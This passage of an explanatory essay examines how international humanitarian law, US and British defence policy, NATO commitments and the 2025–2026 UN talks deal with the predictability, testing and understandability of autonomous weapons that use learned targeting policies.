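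The Protocol does not define "expected" as a mathematical average. If nine strikes in ten harm nobody and the tenth harms nine people, the average is 0.9 but the most likely number is zero, so a staff that reports only the most likely outcome hides the risk. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected from the available information. On that standard, a commander who ignores a forecast of heavy civilian losses cannot defend the attack by saying they hoped for fewer. Including a penalty for civilian deaths in the policy's objective function does not meet the duty to weigh expected harm either, because the penalty was applied during training on other battles and nobody used it to assess this one.

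Precautions include verifying targets, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These are harder when a weapon picks its target after launch, since its operator may not know what it will hit, or when and where. If civilian cars enter an area at random, one every 30 minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 15% during a five-minute search and 86% during an hour-long one. The operator can therefore make the forecast easier by shortening the search, without learning more about the policy.

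These treaties don't list predictability as a separate requirement. Utrecht University's delegate argued at a UN meeting in September 2026 that it is implicit, because judging proportionality and taking precautions depend on people being able to foresee an attack's effects (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

### Reviews of new weapons

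Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Ukraine's delegate told the September meeting that some states have effective procedures without being parties to the Protocol, while some parties have none.

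Retraining a policy can change which targets a weapon attacks without changing its airframe or warhead, so reviewers may not be able to rely on earlier results for years, as they can with a bomb's blast and accuracy. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, calls for a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. British delegates preferred "material", a term more familiar to reviewers, and the group's chair adopted it in a later draft.

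Whether a retrained policy needs a new legal review depends on whether its behaviour has changed materially, which nobody can tell from the weights. Engineers first have to run the old and new versions through the same situations and compare the results, and somebody must plan and pay for that work.

### The US directive

US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and some that leave the selection to an operator. The January 2023 version requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement in advance by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what it may attack, so a person need not approve every strike.

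The directive relies heavily on testing. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions and "against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. After later changes, testers must check that the critical safety features have not degraded. The directive does not give a number for "sufficient confidence", so somebody has to choose the acceptable failure rate. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes ten times as many trials without a failure as showing one below 1%.

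Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The department's AI principles, which the directive applies, add that relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". Neither provision requires a decision policy that people can read. An operator may see which vehicle a weapon has selected and how to stop the weapon without knowing why it selected that vehicle.

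### Duties without methods

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied what the US purchasing rules would tell a programme office to do. They invented a system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a person making the final decision. They then traced it through the planning documents that the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway requires, alongside an ordinary flight-planning program for comparison. An analyst rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Only testing earned "explicit":

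| Concern | What the rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A required test strategy, with guidance on chance behaviour and operating conditions | Whether offices find the AI guidance, which sits outside the core instructions |
| Training data | Plans to protect the data and secure the rights to use it | How accurate the labels must be, and how to record the data's origin |
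| Security and traceability | Continuous security checks, including of suppliers | A record linking each fielded version to its data and weights |
| Upkeep | Monitoring after purchase | How far performance may fall before retraining or a new authorisation |
| Human oversight | Principles on accountability, limits of use and human control | A planning document or review that checks whether an operator can override the system |

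The entry on upkeep shows the practical effect of not specifying a method. Suppose the targeting system was wrong in 5% of its recommendations when the service approved it, and an office now checks 100 recent recommendations and requires retraining if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, this test will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the error rate has doubled, the test will detect the change only 55% of the time. Checking more recommendations would help, but the rules do not specify how many to check or how large a rise in errors matters. Two offices could therefore monitor identical systems, both comply, and reach opposite decisions about whether to keep using them.

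Lugo and Davis found the same documents generally sufficient for the flight-planning program. Its logic is transparent and its outputs are reproducible, so a planner can check a route against the fuel and weather figures. An operator supervising the targeting system has to recognise when it is operating outside its expected conditions, which is harder to write as a checklist.

One analyst, an acquisition professional, assigned the study's ratings, which cover planning documents for an imaginary programme, not the conduct of real offices. The study also leaves out Directive 3000.09, and its targeting system is not an autonomous weapon. Still, the study identifies gaps that a programme office would have to fill by itself. Lugo and Davis propose filling them with required content, such as an annex on training data and explicit triggers for retraining.

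### Britain and NATO

British policy comes closer to requiring that people understand AI systems. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2022, sets out five principles for AI. One requires that systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and another that systems be demonstrably reliable. What people need to understand depends on their role, and may include the system's purpose, how it can fail and when not to use it. Joint Service Publication 936, a November 2024 directive, turns the principles into procedures for defence teams.

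Where a machine-learning system is difficult to explain fully, the policy requires an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible. An audit of outputs is similar to a test record, so a neural network might meet the British principle without anyone explaining its weights.

NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, also calls for both understanding and testing. Applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and their developers should test them within well-defined uses throughout their life. These are political commitments, and each ally implements them through its own rules. As with the American and British texts, somebody has to decide how much understanding is appropriate.

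### The UN talks

States have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a rule. The draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use. This last provision would matter for planning agents that reorder their own goals, if they were connected to weapons.

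Delegates spent much of the final week, in September 2026, arguing over an additional paragraph that called for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Mexico, Spain and Peru supported these terms. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". The British delegate objected that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, but wanted a system's behaviour to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Utrecht's delegate suggested covering the substance of the terms elsewhere in the text, for example by requiring states to keep logs from which investigators could reconstruct what a system did. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep all four terms.

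Under the chair's revised draft of 3 September, states would ensure that a system's use and effects "can be understood". He made this change because understanding itself is difficult to ensure, as he explained in the United Nations transcript. The draft also no longer put explainability on a par with the other three qualities, and Chile's delegate regretted this later that day, according to another United Nations transcript. The final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, omitted all four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

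In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair reported that the requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects had been kept. This is weaker than a requirement that they do understand them. A manufacturer's specialists might be able to work out what a policy will do in a village while the officer who launches the system does not know. The officer's duties under the law of attack would still apply.

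The report was not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument at November's review conference. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters.

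The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, called it a missed opportunity. For now, commanders have the same legal duties as before the talks.

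### Is reliability enough?

The argument over the four terms reflects a disagreement about what people need to know before they rely on a policy. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In November 2026 it again contrasted such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). According to Holland Michel's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, how predictable and understandable a system needs to be depends on its mission, its environment and the person assessing it.

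The main argument for requiring people to understand a policy is that it may face new situations. Suppose a policy attacked armoured vehicles correctly in 99% of its tests, but had learned to recognise them partly by the fact that they drove in columns. Someone who knew this would not use it near a road full of refugees. A commander who had only the test record would not have this warning, and could not tell whether the results applied to that road.

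People who consider reliability sufficient can reply that tests that included civilian convoys would have found this fault without anyone having to read the network. Crews already depend on missile seekers and radar software they could not explain, and commanders depend on soldiers whose brains nobody can inspect. Explanations can also mislead, as in the simulated rescue study, where people liked accounts that did not match the agent's strategy.

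A strict rule that policies must be readable might increase harm to civilians. If an opaque policy harms one civilian in 100 strikes and a readable one harms three, the rule would harm 20 more civilians in 1,000 strikes. Russia's delegate argued at the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, that existing law fully applies to them, and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

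The comparison with other complex weapons is only partly convincing. A crew may not understand a missile's seeker, but a person has often chosen the target, and engineers can usually explain why the seeker fails in heavy rain. When a learned policy selects targets, an opaque system makes the choice on which distinction depends, and its developers may not know why it fails. Soldiers can question an order, explain what they saw and stand trial. Making a commander responsible for a policy does not give the commander such explanations, and punishment after an attack does not replace the judgement that the law requires before it. The figures of one and three civilians are also averages, with the same weakness as the average for towns and open country.

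Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they want to understand. The ICRC's formula is about a weapon's effects, and the British proposal is about explanations for decision-makers. Neither requires anyone to follow every calculation in a network. Existing law supports this narrower demand, because a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects on civilians cannot judge whether they would be excessive.

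How much a commander must know about a policy's workings then depends on where it will operate. A ship's defensive gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea faces a fairly narrow range of situations, so a thorough test record may be enough to foresee its effects. The ICRC (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would narrow the range in a similar way by excluding houses and other objects that become military objectives only through their use. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops at which UNIDIR had delegates apply legal questions to realistic scenarios, a sensible way to find out where a test record is no longer enough. In a town where fighters and residents dress alike, testers could not try every situation that matters. A commander there would need some account of why the policy selects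 its targets, or would have to leave that choice to a person.
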